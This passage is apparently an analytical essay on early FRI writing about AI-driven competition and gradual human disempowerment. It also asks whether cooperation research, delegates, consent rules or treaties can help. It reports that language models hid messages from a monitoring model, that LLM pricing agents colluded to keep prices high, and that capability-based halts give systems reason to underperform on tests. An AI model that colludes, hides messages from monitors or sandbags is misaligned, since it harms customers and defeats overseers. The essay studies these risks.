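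Tomasik (2013) discussed the same process in *The Future of Darwinism*, published on his own website. He expects powerful agents to keep trading favours, since cooperation helps them succeed. Compassion for the powerless doesn't help them in this way, so he thinks it could fade and that future ages might look back on it as an anomaly.

He takes seriously Paul Christiano's reply that someone who wants to fill the universe with happy people has as much reason to gather resources as someone who wants to fill it with copies of himself, since both goals require them. Christiano concluded that selection favours patience rather than selfishness, so altruists' values will spread if altruists are the more patient. Suppose two investors start with equal fortunes and both earn 4% a year, but one reinvests everything while the other spends a quarter of the return. After a century the patient investor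 has 2.6 times as much as the other, and after five centuries 125 times as much.

Tomasik answers that egoists who expect to live for billions of years would be just as patient. Rich egoists will also invest in AI companies, so existing elites or their descendants should get much of the power those companies gain. He guesses that altruism will survive as a minority value.

These arguments deal with very long periods. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and predicts that they will keep growing forever. He thinks people make the same mistake when they expect compassion to keep growing. Values may drift even faster once minds are software, because a program's goals are easier to edit than a brain's. Competing AIs may also rush to improve themselves without checking that their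 goals survive the change.

People could lose their economic and political leverage much sooner than that, and without any change in values. If a bank replaces its clerks with software, the clerks lose their wages and the power to strike as soon as the software works, even if the bank's goals stay the same. In a talk about the world after human labour has become obsolete, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes the worry about whether people can compete from the worry about whether good values can. He thinks the second worry remains even if researchers solve alignment, because a value system that wants only growth and power may outcompete one that also cares about beauty or about preventing suffering.

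Tomasik came close to the worry about leverage while discussing the worry about values. In 2014 Christiano had suggested that the mix of values in the world might stop changing. Machines could adopt their owners' values more faithfully than children or employees do, and more of the world's income would go to investors instead of to workers with values of their own. Tomasik replied that some investors would back Google and others Pets.com, and that wars and revolutions could overturn property rights altogether. Christiano assumed that wages would matter less, and Tomasik didn't dispute this in his replies. But both men were asking whose values would survive, and neither considered what would happen to the people who had lived on those wages.

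Critics doubt that selection will destroy what people value. The economist Robin Hanson points out in *Earth a status report*, on Overcoming Bias, that competition has governed life on Earth for four billion years and brains for at least half a billion. He thinks creatures with brains have had lives worth living on average, and concludes that competition has not destroyed all value. Tomasik would reject the premise that these lives were worth living on average, since he considers Darwinian competition the ultimate cause of all the world's suffering. The disagreement is largely about wild animals, and the history of evolution can't settle it because they judge those animals' lives so differently.

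Another objection concerns the comparison with evolution itself. The AI researcher Dan Hendrycks has argued that natural selection will give AI systems drives for self-preservation and dominance. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine*, reply that evolutionary processes can be more or less Darwinian, and they don't find his argument compelling as it stands. Dog breeders, for instance, can select for tameness. This is a good answer as long as people do the selecting and know what they want. It is weaker if they choose whatever makes the most money, and it doesn't address the harm to the bank's clerks, who lose their jobs even if the software is tame.

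### What others had published first

FRI's Sotala and Gloor openly take most of their discussion of competition from Bostrom, Hanson and the blogger Scott Alexander. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom warned that evolution left to itself could gradually eliminate every form of being that people care about. His 2014 book already connected competition with suffering, describing a mind that works as if running up a steep treadmill and whose next break, 49 years away, will also be its death.

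Alexander's 2014 essay gave many examples of people who have to sacrifice something they value or lose to competitors who sacrifice it. In one, nearly everyone would be better off if all countries halved their armies and spent the money on infrastructure, yet no country has a reason to go first.

Hanson had been writing about economies of uploaded minds for years. He calls the present a "dream time", in which people can act on impulses that evolution hasn't yet weeded out. His 2016 book on uploads is more optimistic than Bostrom's scenario, since he expects uploads to be generally happy even though they work most of the time. Sotala and Gloor object that this depends on a lucky coincidence between what is productive and what is pleasant.

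Hanson also described a gradual economic takeover by machines. In MIT Technology Review's *Human Legacies When Robots Rule the Earth*, he notes that computers have improved exponentially while the rate at which they displace workers has stayed modest and fairly constant. He thinks this is because jobs differ enormously in the computing power they require, so each big improvement in computers lets them do only a few more jobs. Robots may still end up doing nearly every job, perhaps after centuries, and a world dominated by robots could develop gradually from the present one. This closely resembles Tomasik's scenario of trading partners who put people out of business.

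Tomasik drew other parts of his picture from books he had read or read about. He cites J. Storrs Hall's point that an AI would gain power more easily by selling its services than by plotting in secret. He also mentions Gregory Stock's *Metaman*, which describes a global system that uses market forces to bend people's will to its own ends.

Similar passages don't always mean that one author borrowed from another. A few weeks after writing about whether AI would improve itself explosively, Tomasik found nearly the same analysis in Bostrom's new book, with the same symbols in the equation, although Bostrom drew the opposite conclusion.

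FRI's main addition was its interest in suffering. Bostrom and Alexander worried that competition would leave nothing worth having. Sotala and Gloor asked how competition might produce suffering minds, and how that risk compared with the risks from threats, cruelty and badly designed AI. Their remedy, a single aligned superintelligence, might prevent much suffering, but people would keep only as much influence as it allowed.

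### Tomasik's forecasts and the record to 2026

Tomasik thought that powerful countries would not leave AI in private hands indefinitely. He wrote in 2013 that the American military would at some point confiscate the project from Google or Facebook, unless the military was already secretly ahead. He allowed that an AI might improve too suddenly for anyone to react, or that developers might hide or move to a country that would protect them. Otherwise he expected governments to eventually control AI development, or at least to work closely with the companies.

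No government had taken over a leading AI company by December 2026, but the American government had begun working closely with several. In 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let a government institute test their new models before release. In 2025 the Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. In June 2026 the government used export controls to make Anthropic temporarily withdraw models, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026).

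This supports the general idea behind Tomasik's forecast, that a state will not stay out of a technology it considers vital to its security. So far, he has been wrong about how the state would get involved. He imagined soldiers or officials running the research, but private companies have kept building the models, and the government has mostly been their customer and tester. Since he gave no date, a later government takeover could still prove him right.

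His guess about the countries has held up well. The strongest public models in late 2026 came from three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, and Chinese companies were some months behind. But companies have competed as much as states have. The contest looks more like the "Wild West race" he covered in one paragraph than the struggle between governments that most of the essay is about.

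Tomasik's guess about robots was worse. He thought military robots were a likely place for general intelligence to appear first, reasoning that a robot needs clear goals and has to act effectively in the world, while a search engine or a program that sorts pictures can do without general intelligence. The most general systems of 2026 instead descend from programs that learned to predict text. His story about software assistants was more accurate, since in it general AI grew out of Silicon Valley's ordinary products.

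Tomasik was most wrong about timing. In the 2014 essay he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within 50 years, and his median estimate was about 90 years, or around 2104. He warned that such estimates could easily be wrong by a factor of two or even four. Because the research might take so long to pay off, he considered academia or government better suited to it than companies, with Google as a possible exception. In February 2015 he added a note that AI risk had become a mainstream topic far sooner than he had imagined, an early sign that his timeline was too long. By December 2026 AI agents were often finishing software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

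### Why the gap?

FRI's writers may have expected a single winner, which could explain what they left out. If the first team to build a superintelligence takes over the world, it hardly matters what happens to wages beforehand. This explanation fits the essay on arms races, and it fits Gloor's 2016 paper even better. The paper sorts bad outcomes by whether the makers of the first superintelligence control it and have bad aims, almost control it, or don't control it at all. Even a scenario with billions of independent human rulers begins with one AI, whose makers have told it to give each person a planet or a galaxy.

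But the explanation doesn't work for Tomasik after 2013. Early in 2014 a friend persuaded him that limited computing power would make progress slow and spread it through society. He then wrote that no AI company was at all likely to take over the world on its own. Yet he kept revising the arms-race essay until 2016 without removing the claim that the first to build AI could take over the world.

Another explanation is that FRI's writers thought of AI as agents with goals, and a labour market isn't an agent. The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Altruists Should Prioritize Artificial Intelligence* supports this. It goes from the arrival of human-level AI to a possibly rapid jump beyond it, and then to AIs that are indifferent to people and protect their own goals. Tomasik is again the exception, because he expected AI to resemble the economy more than a robot, and by November 2015 he was leaning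 further towards that view. He concluded from this that there would be trouble with assassination drones, computer security and financial crashes, but he didn't mention people losing control of society.

The evidence is better for a deliberate choice. In the 2014 essay Tomasik scored possible projects out of 10 by their value to someone who wants to reduce suffering:

| Project | Score |
|---|---|
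| Find out whether controlled or uncontrolled AI would cause more suffering | 10 |
| Promote AI safety work that aims to prevent suffering | 10 |
| Work on controlling AI and giving it the right values | 4 |
| Study the technology, economics and politics of an AI takeoff, and improve them | 3 |
| Promote cooperation on the values AI should have | 2 |
| Make the arrival of brain uploads safer | 2 |
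| Influence the values of those likely to control AI | 2 |
| Promote a single world power | 1 |

Tomasik gave economics and politics a 3. He agreed that writing about AI needed more economic realism and that many scenarios were still unexplored. But he thought the subject was broad and that other researchers would probably take it up in the coming decades, and he doubted that anyone could do much to change the course of technology. He also much preferred research on AIs that might colonise space to general work on the risks of automation, because he expected space colonisation to multiply suffering.

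For someone with these priorities, human control was valuable only if it reduced suffering. Vinding reports in *Thoughts on AI pause* that Tomasik sees only a 52% chance that AI under human control would lead to less suffering than AI outside it. Vinding, who also writes about reducing suffering, agrees that the answer is unclear. Someone who thinks the odds are close to even has little reason to treat the loss of human influence as a disaster in itself.

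Tomasik could more easily put off studying the future of wages because he thought human-level AI was 90 years away and automation would create work in the meantime. He also expected others to take up the subject, and Critch, Krueger, Kulveit and others did so within about a decade.

Choosing to neglect a whole field does not imply a decision about any one argument within it, and nothing in these writings suggests that anyone at FRI worked out what would happen to people once institutions no longer needed their labour and then set the problem aside.

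The choice was questionable even for people who care mainly about suffering. Althaus and Gloor feared that an economy no longer tied to human interests might create suffering minds for the slightest gain. People who had lost their influence over that economy could not forbid it. How much this matters depends on whether people who kept their influence would use it to protect such minds, which is the doubt behind Tomasik's 52%.

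## Can research on cooperation address economic competition and gradual disempowerment?

FRI's writers left the economics of automation to others, and most later research on cooperation between AI systems has dealt with bargains, threats and small games. This research might still help in an economy where companies hand more and more decisions to AI because their rivals do, if the companies themselves end up worse off and so have a reason to agree to stop. If the companies gain and other people lose, the problem isn't a failed bargain that this research could help repair.

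### When the companies lose too

*The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) models the hopeful case. A firm that gives a worker's task to AI saves an amount s, but laid-off workers spend less, so firms together lose ℓ in sales. If N firms share that loss equally, the firm that automates bears only ℓ/N, so it automates whenever s is greater than ℓ/N.

Suppose automating a task saves a firm 3 but destroys 10 in sales, a loss split equally among all firms. With three firms, each bears 3.33 of the loss, so none automates. With five firms, each bears only 2, so each gains 1 by automating, whatever the others do. Once all five have automated one task each, every firm has saved 3 and lost 10.

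Firms need an agreement they can enforce, because each one earns more by automating even if it admits that restraint would be better for everyone. Cooperation researchers study how to make such agreements. Each firm could promise to keep people in certain jobs as long as the others do. Inspectors could check who really makes the decisions, and a trade body could fine firms that cheat. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* supports this approach, describing many of the risks from interacting AI agents as collective action problems that private companies will do too little about on their own. It also cites theoretical work in which capable agents with nearly identical goals, each faithful to its owner, still produce disastrous results.

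All this assumes that s is less than ℓ. If automating a task saves 12 instead of 3, five firms that all automate gain 2 each and don't want to stop, but the workers still lose their wages.

### Two firms

A smaller example makes the difference easier to see. Two firms can each keep people in charge of their decisions or automate them. Each cell gives firm A's payoff, then firm B's:

| | B keeps people in charge | B automates |
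|---|---|---|
| A keeps people in charge | 10, 10 | 6, 13 |
| A automates | 13, 6 | 8, 8 |

This meets the definition of a social dilemma. Each firm prefers 10 to 8 and to 6, and twice 10 is more than 13 + 6. Greed (13 − 10 = 3) and fear (8 − 6 = 2) both give the firms a reason to automate, so both do, and each gets 8. If they can make an enforceable agreement, each gets 10, and people keep their influence even though they take no part in the agreement.

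If joint automation paid each firm 12 instead of 8, and nothing else changed, both firms would still automate and people would lose just as much influence as before. But the example would fail the test, because each firm would prefer 12 to the 10 it gets when both keep people in charge. No bargain would have broken down, and nobody would have made a threat. A mediator could not help the firms cooperate better, because they would already be at their best joint outcome.

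Joint automation might come to pay 12 because AI gets cheaper, or because automated firms get better at dealing with each other, for example by settling contracts in seconds or checking each other's code. Critch's "production web" grows in the second way. Research that makes machines better at cooperating could therefore remove the firms' own reason for restraint.

Nobody has measured these payoffs for a real industry. A firm has much more reason to worry about mass layoffs if it sells mostly to wage earners than if it sells mostly to other automated firms. An industry's customers could automate over time, so an agreement that its firms want today might not last.

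### People as a third player

Suppose people value their influence at 10 if both firms keep them in charge, 5 if one does and 0 if neither does. With joint automation still paying each firm 12, the totals are:

| Outcome | Both firms together | People | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both keep people in charge | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| One automates | 19 | 5 | 24 |
| Both automate | 24 | 0 | 24 |

If we count people's welfare as well as the firms', automation lowers joint welfare, because the firms gain 4 in total and people lose 10. If the firms can bind themselves to a bargain, people can pay each of them slightly more than 2 not to automate, and keep almost 6 of the 10 they would otherwise lose.

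If the firms can't bind themselves, people have to give them more in the bargain. People could give one firm slightly more than 6, so that it keeps them in charge whatever its rival does, and the other slightly more than 3, so that it isn't tempted by the 13. That leaves people with less than 1, so good commitment devices are worth about 5 points to them in this example.

But adding people to the sum doesn't give them anything to pay with, and those who live on wages have least to offer just when their wages disappear. Their alternative is to make automation costly, through strikes, boycotts or laws. A fine for automating changes the game as follows:

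| Fine | Automating alone pays | Joint automation pays | What keeps people in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13 | 12 | Nothing the firms would agree to |
| 2.5 | 10.5 | 9.5 | An agreement the firms can enforce |
| 4 | 9 | 8 | Each firm's trust that the other will hold back |
| 7 | 6 | 5 | The fine alone |

A fine of 2.5 turns the game back into a social dilemma, in which the firms themselves want an agreement. So research on cooperation can help only once people have enough power to fine each firm more than 2.

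Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, gives a more general condition. In this model people and an AI divide resources, and if the AI is only a tool, its owners take its place. Suppose the other side doesn't care about people at all. Then people can end up better off than they were before AI only if

1 − θ + γ > x

Here θ is the fraction of the AI's full output that it could produce without people, and γ is the fraction that people could make it lose if talks failed. x is the share of resources people need to be as well off as before.

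Suppose people need a fifth of all resources, so x = 0.2. If the AI can produce 70% of its output without them, their cooperation is worth 0.3 and a good deal is possible. If it can produce 90%, their cooperation is worth only 0.1, and they must also be able to impose costs of more than 0.1. Say they can impose costs of γ = 0.15. If the AI's output then grows tenfold and the damage they can do stays the same, γ falls to 0.015 and a good deal is no longer possible.

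Even when the condition holds, people may not get a good deal. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would have if talks failed. For people this may be less than they had before AI, since machines would still compete with them for land and energy. People also have to bargain together, because the AI's owners can make identical groups of suppliers compete until each gets no more than it would without a deal. A small group that controls a bottleneck, such as computer chips, can do well for a long time while everyone else loses.

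Mohseni assumes, without trying to prove it, that people's leverage shrinks as AI improves. If people keep finding new tasks that AI systems need done, θ may never get close to 1. Growth could also make people very cheap to support. Mohseni replies that an indifferent AI would still have no reason to support them. That is a good reply about indifferent AI, but human owners might give up a small share of a huge economy out of mild goodwill.

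### When cooperation does harm

Firms that cooperate at people's expense are an example of a danger Dafoe and colleagues described in 2020, that better cooperation can harm everyone it excludes. Cryptocurrencies, hidden markets and systems for rating each other help criminals cooperate. Interest groups work together to take wealth from the rest of society without producing anything, and a more united country may be more dangerous to its rivals.

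Cooperation can also undermine useful competition, as when bidders in an auction agree on prices. Competition motivates people to make an effort and reveals information they would rather hide, so societies forbid students to share answers in exams and firms to fix prices. Dafoe and colleagues leave open the question of when a gain in cooperative ability is good for society overall. Their hypothesis that such gains usually help applies only if the gains are widely shared, and the people in the two-firm example have no share in them.

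Collusion between AI systems could also weaken human control directly, because many safety methods rely on one AI to check another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* describes a 2024 experiment in which one language model had to hide a message in harmless-looking text while an equally capable model watched. GPT-4 got its message through undetected 26% of the time, and the older GPT-3.5 did so 18% of the time. Neither model had special training in hiding messages. The ability grew with general skill, but both models are far behind those of 2026, so little else about current systems can be inferred from these results.

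### Experiments on pricing

The best evidence on harmful cooperation comes from programs that set prices. In 2020 Emilio Calvano and others studied pricing programs that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that estimates what each action will earn now and later. The programs learned to keep prices above the competitive level, though nobody had told them to and they couldn't communicate. Keppo, Li and colleagues note in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) that this result held when costs, demand and the number of firms changed, but that later studies found it sensitive to details such as how the programs try out different prices.

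Something similar seems to have happened at German petrol stations, which began to adopt pricing software widely in 2017. Margins rose by 28% in markets with two competing stations and by 9% across all markets with competition. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) adds that in the two-station markets, margins rose only after both stations had adopted the software.

Sara Fish and others then tested language models as sellers, in what *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) reports as the first experiments of this kind. These models also kept prices high without instructions to collude. Keppo and colleagues asked whether this would last when the sellers differ, as real companies do. They built most of their agents on the open model DeepSeek-R1, and told them to maximise profit over either a long or a short period. Each agent saw its own price, sales and profit, but not the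 formula for demand. The average results were:

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two short-sighted agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
| One patient agent and one Q-learning program that keeps learning | 8% |
| A larger and a smaller model, both patient | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
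| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Surprisingly, pairing models of unequal ability didn't protect customers, because the larger model led in setting a high price and the smaller one followed.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, used a harsher market in which every customer buys from the cheapest seller. Ordinary learning programs nearly always ended up close to the competitive price, except one called UCB, which kept prices near the maximum when it played itself. With language models, prices depended on how the researchers set up the agents. Agents that named a new price every round, after seeing their rival's past prices, kept prices high. Agents that chose a range of prices every 25 rounds, from a summary of their own results, moved towards the competitive price when they played each other. Bichler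 and colleagues conclude that a regulator who checks only the model and its instructions could miss the cause of high prices.

In these experiments, the machines cooperate successfully at the expense of customers, who pay higher prices, just as people lose out when joint automation has a payoff of 12. High prices were easiest to sustain when there were few sellers, who planned far ahead and could observe each other well. A voluntary agreement to keep people in charge would need much the same conditions. Keppo and colleagues suggest that authorities limit data-sharing and encourage companies to use different algorithms. That would protect customers, but it could also make it harder for companies to hold each other to limits on automation. A law that binds every company avoids this conflict.

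### AI delegates for ordinary people

Kulveit and colleagues suggest giving people AI delegates that represent them faithfully and can keep up with fast-moving competition. There is some evidence that delegates can help. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) reviews a theoretical study in which artificial delegates stood in for absent voters and produced much the same results as full turnout, and an experiment in which people bargained more fairly through a program than in person. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), delegation can increase cooperation in groups facing a shared risk, but it can also make people less aware of what others in the group are doing and intend to do.

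Joseph Low and Oscar Duys built the public test described in *Habermolt* (Low, Duys and colleagues, 2026). An AI agent interviews a user, remembers the answers and joins online debates on the user's behalf. The agents propose statements that everyone might accept, and each agent ranks them. Users can later correct what their agent said, and the platform then recalculates the result.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Delegating Deliberation to AI Representatives* (Low and Duys, 2026) acknowledges several problems with its approach. The interview can shape the opinion it is meant to record. A parent will lean towards a social media ban for under-15s if asked about children's mental health, and against it if asked about state power. The ranking tends to favour bland statements, and someone could send in several agents to sway the result. Few users came back to check on their agents. An agent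 that nobody corrects gradually comes to reflect the company that built the underlying model instead of its user, so the user has handed one more decision to AI.

Low and Duys also accept that predicting someone's vote does little to distribute power. In the two-firm example, a delegate could argue very well on people's behalf and still have nothing to offer or withhold. Weinberg (2026) adds in *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy* that democratic institutions don't yet have the capacity to govern this kind of deliberation.

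Delegates would matter more where they cast binding votes. Many small investors own shares through mutual funds, and a few asset managers vote on their behalf while knowing little about what they want. *Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) explores using AI representatives to give these investors a say. The investors' delegates could vote to keep people in charge of a company even if that reduced its profits. This would help only people with savings, though, and the rich would still have most of the votes.

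### Rules that require human consent

Another proposal is to keep people necessary by law. Kulveit and colleagues mention requiring human oversight of critical decisions, barring AI systems from owning assets, and taxing AI revenue to pay for human participation. They expect such rules to be mostly stopgaps, because the more profit companies lose to a rule, the harder they will try to get around it.

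In the two-firm example, a consent rule works like the fine. Suppose inspectors catch one violation in four. A fine of more than 8 then averages more than 2 per violation, which is enough to make the firms want an agreement of their own. If they can enforce that agreement, people stay in charge. If the firms can't make agreements, the fine has to be more than 24, or more than 6 on average, to keep people in charge. Cooperation research could therefore make a weak law sufficient, which is probably its most useful contribution here.

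The rule still needs somebody to enforce it, and Mohseni shows how enforcement can fail if AI systems do it. Suppose AI systems that respect people leave them 20% of resources, while offenders keep everything and so grow faster. If monitors catch 80% of offenders and take half of what they have, the average penalty is 40%, twice what offenders gain, so offenders die out. But if the monitors come from the same population, they catch fewer offenders as offenders spread. Once more than half the population are offenders, the rest become offenders too. Mohseni recommends choosing monitors from outside the population.

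Consent can also become a formality. A manager who approves a hundred AI recommendations an hour technically complies with the law, and an inspector would have trouble proving that the manager hadn't thought about them. A rule that lets people refuse, and protects them when they do, is harder to reduce to a formality than one requiring only their signature.

### Agreements to slow down

People could also use the leverage they have now to buy time. The most detailed plan comes from MIRI, the institute whose work Tomasik recommended to donors in 2013. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would ban training runs above 10^24 computing operations and monitor those above 10^22. DeepSeek-R1 took about four times the upper limit to train, so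 the ban would cover kinds of models that already existed in 2025. Nobody could keep more than 16 top-end chips, together worth about $500,000, outside monitored buildings.

This plan applies the early writings' remedies for an arms race, with much more detail on verification. Inspectors can check compliance because advanced training takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips. Scher and colleagues admit that the political will doesn't exist yet. They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

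They write that a halt would also help against mass unemployment. But a halt restricts only the training of new models. The two firms could still automate with the AI they already have, and by late 2026 such systems could do a good deal of office work. A treaty on deployment would have to cover who makes decisions inside companies, which is much harder to inspect than chips.

Governments also have more reason to sign a treaty against superintelligence than one against obedient AI that makes a state richer and its citizens less necessary. An uncontrolled AI could kill their leaders too, but the people negotiating may benefit from obedient AI.

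Mohseni argues that people should settle the terms early, while they can still stop the transition, because later terms will reflect the AI's greater power. Mohseni also warns against a rule that halts AI systems purely because they are capable. Such a rule gives every capable system, even one that intends no harm, a reason to do badly on tests.

### What the Cooperative AI Foundation and CLR have done

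The Cooperative AI Foundation has discussed disempowerment but seems to have funded little work aimed directly at it. Its 2025 report on multi-agent risks cites the paper by Kulveit and colleagues in a passage on loss of control. In October 2025, after a retreat, the foundation's *What Would Success Look Like* mentioned the hope that AI tools for cooperation could preserve human agency in an automated world. Retreat participants wanted to start with low-stakes trials, possibly in California, Taiwan or Estonia.

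The Cooperative AI Foundation listed 12 grants in December 2024 and five more in July 2025, with another four still unpublished. None of the 17 listed grants was mainly about disempowerment. The closest was probably a $233,264 grant for Ariel Procaccia at Harvard to study how an AI can serve a whole group whose members have conflicting preferences. The 2025 grants included £74,344 for CLR's research on how models acquire goals such as spite, and a project at Uppsala University to measure coercive abilities.

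A larger programme followed in June 2026, when the Cooperative AI Foundation and its partners, including Google DeepMind and a British government research agency, offered up to $10 million for work on test environments, the behaviour of large networks of agents, systems for identity and commitment, and methods of oversight. The call doesn't mention disempowerment, though research on oversight could be relevant to it. One of the foundation's 14 doctoral fellows for 2026 is studying how agents coordinate covertly, and another is building a test for collusion.

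The Cooperative AI Foundation took up the subject most directly at a workshop in Seoul in July 2026, which it describes in *Supercooperation* (2026). David Duvenaud, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, put the odds that things go well at about one in five. The participants also voted on 33 statements, and the one with the widest agreement was that most current AI tools for cooperation will fail under real political incentives. This is a striking admission because many of the 57 voters build or study such tools, but it is still only an opinion.

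The Center on Long-Term Risk doesn't mention disempowerment in its review of 2025 and plans for 2026. Its bargaining research wouldn't solve the problem without some changes, because safe Pareto improvements protect only the parties to a bargain. For example, two firms could use one to avoid a ruinous price war and still automate every decision.

### A test of the two cases

A laboratory experiment could separate the two cases fairly cheaply, perhaps in one of the virtual marketplaces that the 2026 call invites researchers to build. AI agents would run pairs of firms, and human volunteers would earn money only when firms kept them in charge. Researchers would vary three things:

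- whether joint automation pays each firm 8 or 12
- whether the firms can make binding agreements
- whether the volunteers have no voice, a delegate who can only talk, or a delegate who can impose a fine of 2.5

If the sceptics are right, binding agreements will protect the volunteers when joint automation pays 8, but when it pays 12 they will protect only volunteers who can impose the fine. If agreements or talk alone also protect volunteers at 12, the optimists have a better case than the payoffs suggest. The experiment should run for many rounds and let owners replace agents that earn too little. Otherwise it might only measure the generosity that many language models already show.

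An institutional trial would be slower but more convincing. Japan already has a partial one in Team Mirai, a party that the engineer Takahiro Anno founded in 2025. The party uses AI to turn citizens' complaints into draft policies, and each citizen has to confirm that the summary is right. It won 11 seats in the lower house in February 2026 with almost 7% of the vote. But many of its bills are small and uncontroversial, such as offering boys and men the HPV vaccine. It acts on divisive questions only if there is consensus, so nobody powerful has had to lose much.

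A harder trial would give people a veto that costs somebody money. A large employer, or a government with many similar offices, could pick half its sites at random and let staff there refuse to hand particular decisions to AI, while staff at the other sites would only be consulted. The trial would have to run for several years and include decisions where automation clearly saves money. If management negotiates with the staff who hold a veto, and those sites keep their budgets, institutions can protect people even when the other side would gain by automating. If management moves work and investment to the sites without a veto, the sceptics are right that competition undermines such protections, and only a rule that covers every site and every competitor would have a chance of protecting people.
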